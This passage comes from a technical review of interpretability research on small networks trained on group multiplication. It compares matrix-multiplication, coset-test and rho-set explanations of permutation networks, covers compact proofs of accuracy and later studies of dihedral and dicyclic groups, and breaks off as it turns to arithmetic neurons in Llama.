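| ρ(ab) | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| Other | 10.6% | 12.1% |

The agreement depends on the spacing of the neuron's values. If four of the five values were equal, for instance, the share of ρ(ab) would fall to about 5%. Even so, a neuron that only compares two labels can produce these measurements without multiplying any matrices.

The coset account also explains the 2023 ablations. Whether ab sends 5 to 1 is a function in the space of ρ(ab), so removing that space from the activations removes the results of every test. The results of the 25 tests are the entries of the 5×5 permutation matrix of ab, which contains the standard irrep. The two accounts therefore largely agree about the inputs and output of the hidden layer, but disagree about how the network computes the output from the inputs.

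Coset tests also need fewer neurons than matrix multiplication. At four neurons per test, all 25 tests would take 100 of the 2023 network's 119 standard neurons. The formula suggested for matrix multiplication would take more than 119.

### What did not replicate

The disagreement is mostly about interpretation. Stander and colleagues reproduced almost all of the 2023 analytical results, with help from the published code and the first authors, but did not repeat every ablation exactly.

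Stander and colleagues could not replicate two of the 2023 paper's claims. Apart from the sign irrep, they found no evidence that the embeddings store an irrep's matrices as a lookup table, or that the hidden layer multiplies those matrices. They think the underlying problem was that the 2023 paper had no precise mechanism for multiplying matrices in a network with one hidden layer. Without one, the paper could show that the predicted quantities were present but could not test the individual steps.

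### Predictions specific to cosets

Stander and colleagues list four findings that they think only the coset account explains. One is that the loss is lower with the absolute value, but for the reasons given above, this doesn't distinguish between the accounts.

The discrete values of L and R are much stronger evidence. A neuron in the standard irrep can combine 16 matrix entries in any proportions, and most combinations take many different values over the 120 permutations. The matrix-multiplication account doesn't explain why nearly all neurons use combinations that are constant on large cosets.

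The output weights of neurons that test for the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that share only a family of conjugate subgroups, the average was −0.2%, although such neurons often use the same irrep. The high correlation is expected if several neurons add evidence about the same coset. The low correlation is less informative, because an irrep with 16 matrix entries allows neurons that use it to have unrelated output weights.

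The remaining argument is that subgroups and irreps don't match one to one. The permutations of five objects have 156 subgroups but only seven irreps. Which of the two five-dimensional irreps the circuits based on a pentagon's symmetries concentrated on varied between runs. Under the matrix-multiplication account, these would be different circuits, but Stander and colleagues consider their behaviour identical.

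Their list of subgroups and irreps also suggests why networks learned the standard irrep more often than the standard-sign irrep, a result that surprised Chughtai and colleagues in 2023. A function in the standard irrep can be constant on each coset of a subgroup with only five cosets. The standard-sign irrep requires at least ten cosets, and the six-dimensional irrep, which never appeared in 50 runs, requires at least 20. If training favours neurons that take few distinct values, this would produce roughly the observed frequencies. The fit isn't perfect, because the two five-dimensional irreps require six and ten cosets but appeared about equally often.

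### Responses from the first authors and later work

The exchange seems to have been friendly. In the 2024 paper's acknowledgements, Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

Later researchers have taken up both sides of the dispute. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues report coset and approximate coset circuits for the symmetries of regular polygons. The forum post *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested* treats the two accounts as competing hypotheses, while Wu and colleagues criticise both as incomplete.

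## A combined account of the permutation networks, checked by proof

Chughtai and colleagues described the permutation networks as multiplying matrices, and Stander and colleagues described them as testing coset membership. Wu and colleagues trained the same kind of network and found structure that both groups had missed. Each neuron's input weights come from a small set of vectors that an irrep's matrices permute among themselves. It follows that each neuron uses a single irrep and that its input weights are constant on cosets. Wu's group then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. This worked for about half of the networks they trained.

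### Vectors that trade places

For an irrep ρ, a ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that every matrix ρ(g) permutes among themselves. The corners of an equilateral triangle are a ρ-set for the standard irrep of S₃, because the triangle's rotations and reflections move corners to corners. For permutations of five objects, the standard irrep permutes five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, one point per object. Wu and colleagues also recovered ρ-sets from the weights of networks trained on other groups. They found the corners of a tetrahedron for permutations of four objects and those of an icosahedron for even permutations of five.

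Applying all the matrices to any starting vector produces a ρ-set, but that set usually has as many members as the group has elements. The ρ-sets in the trained networks are much smaller.

Each neuron uses two members of the ρ-set, s and t, and another vector, v:

L(a) = sᵀρ(a)v, R(b) = −vᵀρ(b)t, U(c) = −sᵀρ(c)t.

A complete circuit has one neuron for each pair (s, t), including pairs where s = t, and all its neurons share the same v. Several neurons can represent one pair, as long as every pair has the same total weight. A network usually contains several such circuits, and the sign irrep has a simpler one.

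These formulas describe coset tests. We call the number vᵀs the height of s. In the triangle, for example, L(a) is the height of the corner that a sends to s, and R(b) is minus the height of the corner that b sends t to. If these are the same corner, L(a) and R(b) cancel, and ab sends t to s. The neuron worked out in the previous section has exactly this form, with object 1 as s, object 5 as t and heights of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

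The cosets also follow. Multiplying a on the left by a permutation that fixes s doesn't change L, so L is constant on the right cosets of the subgroup fixing s. R is likewise constant on the left cosets of the subgroup fixing t. These two subgroups are conjugate because some element of the group sends s to t.

### Why the logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹

Adding up all the neurons of a circuit gives

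logit(c | a, b) = −Σ sᵀρ(c)t · ReLU(sᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b)t),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s, t). Now let s′ = ρ(a⁻¹)s and t′ = ρ(b)t. Since ρ(a⁻¹) and ρ(b) only permute the ρ-set, s′ and t′ also run over all pairs, in a different order. The value inside the ReLU becomes vᵀs′ − vᵀt′, which no longer contains a or b. In the output weight, s = ρ(a)s′ and t = ρ(b⁻¹)t′, so the matrices combine into one:

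logit(c | a, b) = −Σ s′ᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)t′ · ReLU(vᵀ(s′ − t′)).

The inputs and the candidate answer now appear only in the product a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Wu and colleagues call a function with this property bi-equivariant. If we multiply a on the left by g and b on the right by h, the logit that belonged to each answer c now belongs to gch. The right answer's logit and its lead over the best wrong answer are therefore the same for all inputs, so checking a single pair (a, b) is enough to check all of them.

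This step needs both the complete set of pairs and the shared v. If some pairs are missing, reordering the sum changes which terms it contains. If v varies between neurons, the heights inside the ReLU still depend on the inputs after the change of variables.

### The triangle worked out

For permutations of three objects, let the corners be unit vectors and choose v so that corners 1, 2 and 3 have heights 1, 0 and −1. Of the nine pairs (s′, t′), ReLU leaves only the three in which s′ is higher than t′. These are (1, 2) and (2, 3), where the height difference is 1, and (1, 3), where it is 2.

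The product of a corner with itself is 1, and its product with either of the others is −½. If a⁻¹cb⁻¹ is the identity, no corner moves, so the three terms add up to ½ + 1 + ½ = 2. If it is the swap (12), corner 2 lands on corner 1. That term changes from ½ to −1, and the score falls to 0.5. The other scores work the same way:

| a⁻¹cb⁻¹ | Corners that move up | Total climb | Score | Standard character |
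|---|---|---|---|---|
| e (c is right) | none | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (12) | 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (23) | 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (13) | 3 to 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| (123) | 3 to 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| (132) | 2 to 1 and 3 to 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Each answer's score equals 2 minus 1.5 times its total climb, which is the combined height gained by all corners that move up. The climb is never negative and is zero for the right answer, so no other answer can score higher. The right answer wins by 1.5. The same rule holds, with different constants, for the standard irrep with any number of objects.

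The right answer can tie with a wrong one. Suppose v lies on a mirror axis of the triangle and points to corner 1, so that the heights are 1, −½ and −½. The swap (23) then exchanges two corners of equal height, so neither moves up. It scores 1.5, the same as the identity, while the other four permutations score −0.75. Wu and colleagues prove that no wrong answer scores higher than the right one for any v, but their proof allows ties like this one. A tie can occur only if two members of the ρ-set have the same height, because a permutation that changes any member's height must move at least one member up. Their proof covers ρ-sets in which the group can send any two different members to any other two. Among the permutations of five objects, this applies to the five points of the standard irrep and to a set of six points in one of the five-dimensional irreps.

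The climb rule also explains why one neuron per pair is enough, without the second neuron of opposite sign used in the coset account. A permutation that moves one object down must move another up, so when ReLU sets one neuron's output to zero, another neuron in the circuit still penalises the wrong answer. A complete circuit for five objects therefore needs only 25 neurons.

The scores differ from the character. All three swaps have character 0, but in the table one scores −1 and the other two score 0.5. The character explains 80% of the variance in the triangle's scores, and 53% with five objects and evenly spaced heights. This is another reason, besides the leftover terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b), why characters explained only part of the logits in the permutation networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained.

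### What the earlier accounts left open

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier teams made correct observations about individual neurons but did not explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues treated the ReLU step as a black box. They knew that a neuron's weights were some combination of an irrep's matrix entries, but they did not know which combination, and how the neurons work together depends on that combination.

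The coset account left different gaps. It allowed any L and R that cancel whenever ab lies in a given coset, including some that are useless because their sum is also close to zero for many products outside the coset. It required only that the output weights be lower inside the coset than outside, and it omitted the output bias, which was large in the networks that Wu's group trained. The ρ-set formulas leave much less freedom. For a neuron that tests whether ab sends object 5 to place 1, U has one value on that coset and another everywhere else, and these two values are the same in the other 24 tests.

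Coset structure also doesn't explain why a neuron would avoid mixing irreps. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup remains so when a constant is added, and that constant belongs to the trivial irrep. The F₂₀ example showed that a function can belong to a single irrep without being constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must have the form sᵀρ(a)v, where s belongs to a ρ-set with fewer members than the group. For L alone, their description is therefore equivalent to the two earlier ones combined. Their new findings are the links between L, R and U and between different neurons.

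They also repeated the interventions Stander and colleagues had relied on, this time on networks that add modulo 53, where there are no useful cosets. The effects went in the same direction as in the original experiments, so these interventions can't confirm a coset circuit.

The earlier match between coset counts and the irreps that networks prefer now has a possible reason, the number of neurons in a complete circuit:

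| Irrep of the permutations of five objects | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| First of dimension five | 6 | 36 |
| Second of dimension five | 10 | 100 |
| Standard-sign | 10 | 100 |
| Dimension six | 20 | 400 |

(The paper's table gives 12 for the second five-dimensional irrep, but the subgroup listed there has 12 elements and therefore ten cosets.) A network with 128 neurons is too small for a complete six-dimensional circuit. It can fit a standard-sign circuit, but such a circuit takes four times as many neurons as a standard one.

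*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, illustrates the two accounts side by side for S₃. It shows the coset circuit as a sieve, in which each neuron filters out some of the wrong answers, and the ρ-set circuit as a flat boundary that separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The boundary is flat because the score is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹). For the standard irrep, both pictures describe the same weights.

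### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, which researchers had first tried on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. A program called a verifier takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and computes an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a wrong explanation can make the computed accuracy uselessly low but never higher than the network's true accuracy.

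Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation. A good explanation should make it possible to get close to that number with less work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that these two aims, a tight bound and a short proof, pull against each other. (The length of the proof is proportional to the verifier's running time.)

For the ρ-set account, the explanation consists of a label for each neuron that gives its irrep and its vectors. The verifier then works in four steps:

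1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the ρ-set formulas exactly.
2. It computes how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. Because the logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, one pair of inputs is enough.
3. For each pair (a, b), it calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real and the idealised weights could reduce that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

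In the third step, the verifier saves time by not computing every logit of both networks. It relies instead on the fact that a weighted sum can't exceed the Euclidean length of the weight vector times that of the activation vector. This takes one pass over the neurons for each pair of inputs, whereas brute force, which tries every input, takes one pass for each pair and each candidate answer. The verifier's work should therefore grow more slowly by a factor of |G|, the size of the group, which is 120 here. The measured saving was much smaller: the verifier was about three times faster, taking 0.75 seconds on average against 2.20 for brute force.

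That comparison leaves out the time needed to find the explanation. An automated search fits matrices to each neuron's weights and groups the resulting vectors into clusters. The clustering was unreliable, so the researchers ran it several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound. They could do this because every bound is valid, but the repeated runs meant that the whole method was no faster than trying all 14,400 pairs. The running time in the comparison is used to measure how much the explanation simplifies the network.

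### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects, all on the same 40% of the table but from different random starting weights. The networks' actual accuracy averaged 100%. The verifier proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks that fitted the ρ-set description and 50.4% for all 100, which implies that the other 45 contributed almost nothing:

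| Networks | Number | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the description, strong bound | 45 | At least 95% |
| Fit the description, weaker bound | 10 | Between 54% and 77% on average |
| Don't fit the description | 45 | About 0% |

(The range for the middle row follows from the two averages.) For the networks that fitted the description, the idealised versions also had a lower loss than the originals, so the deviations from the formulas seem to be imperfections rather than a hidden part of the algorithm.

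A second verifier, based only on cosets, proved no useful bound for any network. It averaged each neuron's input weights over the relevant cosets and assumed the worst about everything the coset account leaves unspecified. The right answer still led in the idealised networks, but by less than the allowance for errors. The researchers trained separate networks without an output bias for this test, because the bias alone would have made the bound useless. The score of zero is weaker evidence against the coset account than it appears, because Wu's group wrote both verifiers and acknowledges that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

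The 55 networks without a strong bound fall into two groups. In the ten that fit the description, the idea seems right but the weights deviate too much for the error limit. The other 45 depart from the description itself, in one of two ways:

- **The vector v varies between neurons.** These networks have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck at a poorer solution. Their v's are not arbitrary, however, and all lie in one plane.
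- **Some pairs (s, t) have no neuron.** Wu's group speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as cosine neurons approximate an integral in modular addition.

All 100 networks had neurons that used single irreps and were constant on cosets, so these two properties, which earlier teams had reported, don't determine how the neurons work together. The researchers say they noticed the gaps in their account only because they tried and failed to prove bounds.

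Despite these failures, the 45 networks may still use a related algorithm. Wu and colleagues found the same form of individual neuron, with one v for both inputs, in every group they examined. For the standard irrep, such a neuron is still silent whenever ab sends t to s, so it never penalises the right answer, even if other neurons have a different v or are missing. But some wrong answers may get too small a penalty on some inputs. The elimination argument of Stander and colleagues may thus describe more networks than the ρ-set circuit does, although it doesn't guarantee their accuracy.

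The main network from 2023 may be one of these. The standard character explained about 79% of the variance in its logits that the sign character did not explain, well above the 53% expected from a single v with evenly spaced heights. Averaging over several v's would bring the scores closer to the character, and averaging over all directions would make them match it exactly.

The description did no better on the other groups, failing for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on even permutations of five. In both cases, missing pairs were much more common than in networks trained on all permutations of five objects. An icosahedron has 12 corners and therefore 144 pairs, and the networks often left some out even with 256 neurons. The published abstract therefore calls the work "a step towards unifying" the earlier explanations, whereas the first version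 claimed to unify them.

With this method, Wu's group couldn't prove meaningful bounds on the loss, which also depends on how confident a network is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) considers how to extend compact proofs with sparse crosscoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations using fewer active features.

### A theorem for every finite group

He and colleagues approached the same neurons from the theory of training. Besides showing that each neuron settles on a single irrep, their June 2026 theorem for finite groups describes the weights within that irrep. For an irrep with real matrices, the weights can be written as

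L(a) = tr(ρ(a)A), R(b) = tr(ρ(b)B), U(c) = tr(ρ(c)C).

According to the theorem, A, B and C all end up with rank one, meaning each is a column vector times a row vector. C also becomes a positive multiple of BA, and similar relations give A and B each in terms of the other two matrices.

The ρ-set neurons have exactly this form. Since sᵀρ(a)v = tr(ρ(a)vsᵀ), their matrices are

A = vsᵀ, B = −tvᵀ, C = −tsᵀ.

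Each matrix has rank one, and BA = −t(vᵀv)sᵀ equals C times the squared length of v. Wu and colleagues had measured both properties in trained ReLU networks. They guessed the relation between C and BA by analogy with modular addition, where the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

Training leads to rank one for much the same reason that cosine neurons settle on one frequency. Early in training, the weights change in the direction that most increases an "energy", the agreement between C and BA, while L, R and U each keep a fixed size. Dividing each matrix's strength between two directions lowers this energy, just as dividing it between two frequencies lowered the margin. Training can in principle stop at such a divided state, but the state is unstable, and He and colleagues prove that training from a random start reaches it with probability zero.

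The theorem assumes the squared activation, the complete table and the small logits already mentioned. It also assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

A second stage of training then freezes the directions of the weights and only increases their overall scale. This drives the loss to zero if the right answer already has the highest logit for every input. He and colleagues prove that condition only for commutative groups in which no irrep except the trivial one is its own conjugate. For other groups they rely on experiments, including one in which the network reached 100% accuracy on a noncommutative group of 21 elements.

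The theorem explains the form of a single neuron but not the ρ-sets. It allows s, t and v to be any vectors, and the energy stays the same if each of them rotates to a new direction, so nothing in this stage of training favours the five special points. With vectors in arbitrary directions, L would usually have a different value for each of the 120 permutations, and the coset pattern would not appear. The pattern in trained networks must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out, such as ReLU, weight decay or the incomplete training table. The theorem also doesn't explain why most networks share one v across a whole circuit. Wu's group offer the partial explanation that a shared v gives the right answer the same margin for all inputs, as the theory of large margins requires.

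*Sequential Group Composition* extends this kind of analysis to products of more than two elements. A network with one hidden layer has to cancel the by-products of all the inputs at once, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of elements. For addition modulo 113, the paper's construction uses 336 neurons for two numbers and 5,376 for five. A recurrent network could instead reuse the two-element circuit at each step without becoming wider. The paper constructs such a network but doesn't prove that training finds it. In an experiment on a commutative group, trained recurrent networks learned irreps one at a time, and the weights connecting one step to the next mostly kept different irreps separate.

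## Dihedral, dicyclic and elementary abelian groups

Most of the evidence comes from cyclic groups and from permutations of five objects. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that approximate cosets connect the two cases, and they presented this as an idea that researchers could test on other groups. Later studies trained networks on elementary abelian groups, dihedral groups (the symmetries of regular polygons) and dicyclic groups. Some of these groups are poor tests of whether a network uses matrix multiplication or coset tests, because a neuron that uses a single irrep looks like a coset neuron in either case.

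### Lists of numbers modulo a prime

In an elementary abelian group, or elementary p-group, each element is a list of numbers modulo a prime p, and the operation adds two lists entry by entry. *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in networks trained on these groups activate only on cosets.

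These cosets come from the irreps. For lists of two numbers modulo 3, each irrep corresponds to a wave of the form cos(2π(k₁x₁ + k₂x₂)/3), up to a phase. With k₁ = k₂ = 1, the wave depends only on x₁ + x₂ modulo 3, so it has one value on the subgroup {(0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1)} and one value on each of its other two cosets. The same holds for every prime and every nonzero frequency, as long as the lists have at least two entries. A neuron that depends on only one irrep is therefore constant on each coset, so finding coset neurons in these groups isn't evidence for one account over the other.

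McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm a multidimensional Chinese remainder theorem. The comparison fits better here than for a prime modulus, because no single wave is enough to determine the answer. In the example, x₁ + x₂ = 0 leaves three candidates. If a second group of neurons computes that x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, only (2, 1) remains.

They also found that the networks represent the inputs as a torus in four dimensions. Networks with separate weights for a and b form the same shape in modular addition, but here each point on the torus stands for a pair of cosets. For lists of two numbers modulo 3, the 81 input pairs would land on only nine points.

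The strength of a neuron's activation follows the Lee metric, which measures distance the shorter way round a circle. Modulo 7, for example, 1 and 6 are two steps apart. A single cosine wave over correctly ordered cosets would produce the same pattern, because a cosine falls equally on both sides of its peak.

He et al. trained a network with a squared activation on a related commutative group, whose elements are pairs of a number modulo 3 and a number modulo 5. Each neuron again settled on one frequency, and all frequencies appeared about equally often. Their formula for the output has false peaks at 2a and 2b, as the formula for modular addition does when the two inputs share phases. But they also report that the two inputs have independent phases, which should make those peaks cancel.

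### Symmetries of a polygon

A dihedral group consists of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. Chughtai and colleagues included the groups for polygons with 59 and 61 sides among their matrix-multiplication examples. In a 2025 workshop paper, McCracken and colleagues instead report that pre-activations in networks trained on dihedral groups concentrate on cosets and approximate cosets.

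A hexagon shows how both can arise from one irrep. Suppose a neuron has the ρ-set form, with the hexagon's corners as the ρ-set. Then L(a) is the height, along some fixed direction, of the corner that a brings to the top. One rotation and one reflection bring each corner to the top, so L has the same value for both. These pairs are the right cosets of the non-normal subgroup {e, s}, where s is the reflection that fixes the top corner. If the neuron has frequency 2, opposite corners also get the same height, and the cosets have four elements. With 59 sides, no two corners coincide at any nonzero frequency, but neighbours on the relabelled polygon have similar heights, so the active inputs form an approximate coset.

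For a large polygon, however, nearly any neuron in a two-dimensional irrep would show this pattern. L(a) can be written as uᵀρ(a)v, which is exactly constant on such pairs if u lies on a mirror line of the polygon. With 59 sides, the mirror lines are only about 3 degrees apart, so every vector is within about 1.5 degrees of one. The pattern would be more informative for polygons with few sides.

*Deep neural networks divide and conquer dihedral multiplication*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the coset description to transformers and to clusters of neurons. It clusters neurons with similar activations and matches each cluster to a Cayley graph, the diagram of dots and arrows described earlier. Each cluster computes which class of elements contains the answer, and the output weights add up the results. The number of clusters grows only logarithmically, as it does in modular addition. The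 paper conjectures that networks divide up every group this way.

Groups of even permutations need a more general description. An abstract from July 2026, listed by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, identifies the representations there as Schreier coset graphs, which have a dot for each coset instead of each element. If the subgroup is normal, its cosets form a group and the graph is an ordinary Cayley graph, but the even permutations of five objects have no normal subgroups apart from the one-element subgroup and the whole group.

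### Two groups with the same character table

*Irreducible representations versus cosets*, an unreviewed forum study from June 2026, looked for groups that could help distinguish the two accounts. Both accounts predict that the logits will resemble characters, so the author chose two groups with the same character table. Measurements that depend only on characters cannot distinguish these groups, so any difference between the trained networks must have another source.

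The dihedral group of a polygon with 52 sides has 104 elements, of which 52 are rotations and 52 are reflections. The dicyclic group of the same size also has 52 rotations, but applying any of its other 52 elements twice gives a half turn, whereas applying a reflection twice gives the identity.

| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional irreps | 4 | 4 |
| Two-dimensional irreps | 25 | 25 |
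| Two-dimensional irreps that are quaternionic | 0 | 13 |
| Subgroups with two elements | 53 | 1 |

A quaternionic irrep has a real-valued character, but its matrices need complex entries. The groups differ in their subgroups, which matter to the coset account, and in whether all their irreps can be written with real matrices, which matters to the other account.

The study trained one-layer transformers on 40% of each group's multiplication table. The first version used 38 random seeds per group, and a later, longer version used 138. Both also include networks with one hidden layer.

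### Calibration on addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113, where the answer is well known, was the first test of the measurements. Three irreps held 94% of the energy (the squared size of the weights) in the embedding. Removing any one of them raised the test loss by 9 to 17, while removing any other irrep raised it by less than 0.05. With only those three, the network still answered 97% of unseen examples correctly.

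The predicted form of the logits fitted much less well. Functions of a + b − c at the three frequencies explained only about 55% of the variance, although the author had expected more than 90%. The network did add the inputs, since 98% of the variance depended on a and b only through their sum. The shortfall came mostly from how the network compared that sum with c. Suppose the output weights give the cosine and sine parts different strengths, α and β. Then

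α cos ω(a + b) cos ωc + β sin ω(a + b) sin ωc = ½(α + β) cos ω(a + b − c) + ½(α − β) cos ω(a + b + c).

The last wave disappears only if α and β are equal. The author found leftover waves of this kind, along with multiples of the main frequencies produced by the ReLU layer. About 90% of the unexplained variance was in 18 of the 12,769 components, whereas memorisation would have spread it much more widely. So a network can rely on a few irreps even if its logits don't closely match the textbook formula.

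### Learning times

The dicyclic group was clearly harder to learn:

| | Dihedral | Dicyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers that generalised | 129 of 138 | 112 of 138 |
| Median training steps before generalising | 18,500 | 37,700 |
| Transformers stuck in memorisation | 0 | 17 |
| Steps needed with one hidden layer | About 5,700 | About 15,800 |

In the dicyclic transformers, the real two-dimensional irreps formed well before the network generalised. The quaternionic ones formed last, a median of about 10,500 steps later and close to generalisation. According to the paper, neither account of the finished circuit predicts this delay, and the timing alone doesn't show what caused it.

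Representation theory explains why a network can't generalise on the dicyclic group until it learns the quaternionic irreps. All the other irreps assign the identity matrix to the half turn. A network that used only those irreps would give the same score to any candidate c and to c combined with a half turn, so it could be right at most half the time. In the dihedral group, real irreps can distinguish the two candidates.

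The scoring rule that Marchetti, Kunin and Myers derived in *Sequential Group Composition* may explain why the quaternionic irreps form late. A real two-dimensional irrep scores 0.71, but the same calculation gives only 0.5 for a two-dimensional quaternionic irrep, because real weights need four dimensions to represent it. Networks should therefore learn the quaternionic irrep later, which matches the observed order, although the rule doesn't cover transformers or ReLU. Width may also matter, since transformers four times as wide took about equally long on the two groups, but the author ran only four seeds for each.

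The dicyclic group also seems to be an exception to the rank-one theorem by He and colleagues. In a two-dimensional quaternionic irrep, any nonzero real weights give an invertible matrix, which has rank two.

### Why the coset probes found nothing

The study looked for coset structure using linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a chosen property from a network's activations. Each probe was trained to identify which coset of a normal subgroup contained the product ab. Many were 100% accurate, but irreps could supply the same information, so the study compared each probe with a reference that used only the irreps holding an unusually large share of the network's embedding, typically four or five.

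The probes did no better than the reference. In the first version, their accuracy averaged 0.055 lower for the dihedral group and 0.044 lower for the dicyclic group. The larger sample gave the same result. In networks with one hidden layer, the dihedral probes were ahead by 0.019, but the confidence interval just included zero. The author concludes that the study "rules out a coset advantage".

That conclusion is too strong, because the probes covered only normal subgroups. If N is normal, the functions constant on its cosets are exactly the combinations of matrix entries from irreps that assign the identity matrix to every element of N. Information about these cosets is therefore always information about whole irreps. A probe could beat the reference only by using irreps that the reference left out, so the comparison could hardly have favoured cosets.

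Restricting the probes to normal subgroups also removed the difference that made the pair useful. The two groups share a character table, which determines a group's normal subgroups, so each has seven to test, with the same sizes. The dihedral group also has 52 two-element subgroups generated by reflections, which the dicyclic group lacks, but these are not normal, so the study never tested them.

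The coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found for permutations of five objects mainly use non-normal subgroups, such as the permutations that fix a particular object. Probes limited to normal subgroups would have detected the sign neurons but missed all 25 tests of where a permutation sends an object.

Adding non-normal subgroups would not be enough. The results of coset tests are themselves combinations of irrep entries, so subtracting everything the irreps can provide would hide a working coset circuit. Checking whether each neuron's input weights are constant on cosets would be more direct. In 12 of the 13 quaternionic irreps, only the identity fixes any nonzero vector, so a neuron that uses one of these irreps can't be constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup. If dicyclic networks rely on such neurons, they must work without exact coset tests, which would be evidence against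 a purely coset-based account.

The author also considered removing the part of the activations that no coset could explain. This was impossible in these transformers, because the directions that separate cosets already filled all 64 dimensions of the network's internal state.

### Matrix entries against traces

The other measurement compared two fits to the logits, one using all the entries of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹ and the other using only the trace. The gap between them is the share of the variance that the extra entries explain. Modulo 113, the gap was zero, as it should be for 1×1 matrices.

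| Networks | Matched seeds | Dihedral gap | Dicyclic gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, first version | 27 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Transformers, later version | 105 | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.0019 |
| One hidden layer, later version | 31 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.0005 |

In the first version, the author called the result "a real null" and said that a larger sample had made the lack of a difference clearer. With still more seeds, the difference became statistically significant. But it is small and partly depends on a few dihedral networks with large gaps. Without the ten largest gaps, it is no longer significant. The author had predicted a larger gap for the dicyclic group and can't explain why the dihedral gap was larger instead.

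The measurement is also poorly suited to the circuits Wu and colleagues described, whose logits depend on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. This product and abc⁻¹ are both the identity for the right answer, and for these two groups they always have the same character, but their matrices otherwise differ. Averaging such a circuit's logits over all inputs with the same abc⁻¹ leaves only a multiple of the character. A complete circuit of this type would therefore have a gap of zero, even though its logits depend on more than the character. The measured gaps show some additional structure in the logits, but they don't show whether the network multiplies matrices. The comparison also covers only one pair of groups, so the differences may not come from quaternionic irreps in general.

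### Looking for familiar algebraic ideas

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked what they could learn about a group from a trained network without working out the network's algorithm. They trained transformers and networks without attention on 15 groups: seven cyclic groups, the permutations of four, five and six objects, and five dihedral groups. They looked for signs of commutativity, the identity element and subgroups.

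Kvinge and colleagues tested for commutativity by measuring how often a network gave the same answer to (a, b) and (b, a), whether or not it was correct. During training on addition modulo 100, this agreement rose faster than the agreement between other pairs with the same sum. The internal activations for (a, b) and (b, a) were also more alike than those for other pairs with the same sum. They conclude that networks learn some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one. They also note that the design of a transformer makes this result more likely, because it uses the same embedding for a number in either position.

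In a harder test, they left every pair containing a particular number out of the training data. The network still gave the same answer for both orders of such a pair more often than independent random guesses would. It needn't have learned anything about the missing number to do this, since a network that treats its two inputs alike will give the same answer for both orders even if the number's embedding is arbitrary.

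They found no sign that networks treat the identity as special. Accuracy on pairs containing e rose along with overall accuracy, as would be expected from the circuits Wu and colleagues described, which give the right answer the same lead for every pair. No network could reliably answer ge or eg for an element g that it had never received as an input. But the inputs are arbitrary symbols, and training gave the network no information about which element g's symbol stood for, so it could have failed this test even if it did treat the identity as special.

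Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether a and b both belonged to a subgroup H, and compared them with probes for random sets of the same size. The subgroup probes usually did much better, especially in later layers, although some networks answered accurately even when their probes performed near chance. Accuracy on pairs within a subgroup always rose and fell with overall accuracy.

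Some of this variation is expected if different networks learn different irreps. For addition modulo 100, frequency 50 separates even numbers from odd ones, and frequencies 20 and 40 identify multiples of 5. A network that learned other frequencies would be less likely to retain this information. All the probed subgroups reported in the study were normal, so it too leaves non-normal subgroups untested.

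Training time also seemed to matter for permutations of five objects. Probes detected the even permutations in transformers that took more than 100 passes through the data to learn the task, but not in those that took 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that slower training, as in grokking, may produce cleaner solutions with more of the group's structure.

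## Periodic neurons in language models that do arithmetic

Language models learn some arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and several contain neurons that respond periodically to the numbers in a prompt. The most detailed case is in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. It traces how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

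### An addition module in Llama

Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama works out which month is six months after August, it turns August into 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 and only later turns 14 into February. It does not add modulo 12 directly, as a small network would, even though it represents the months on a circle.

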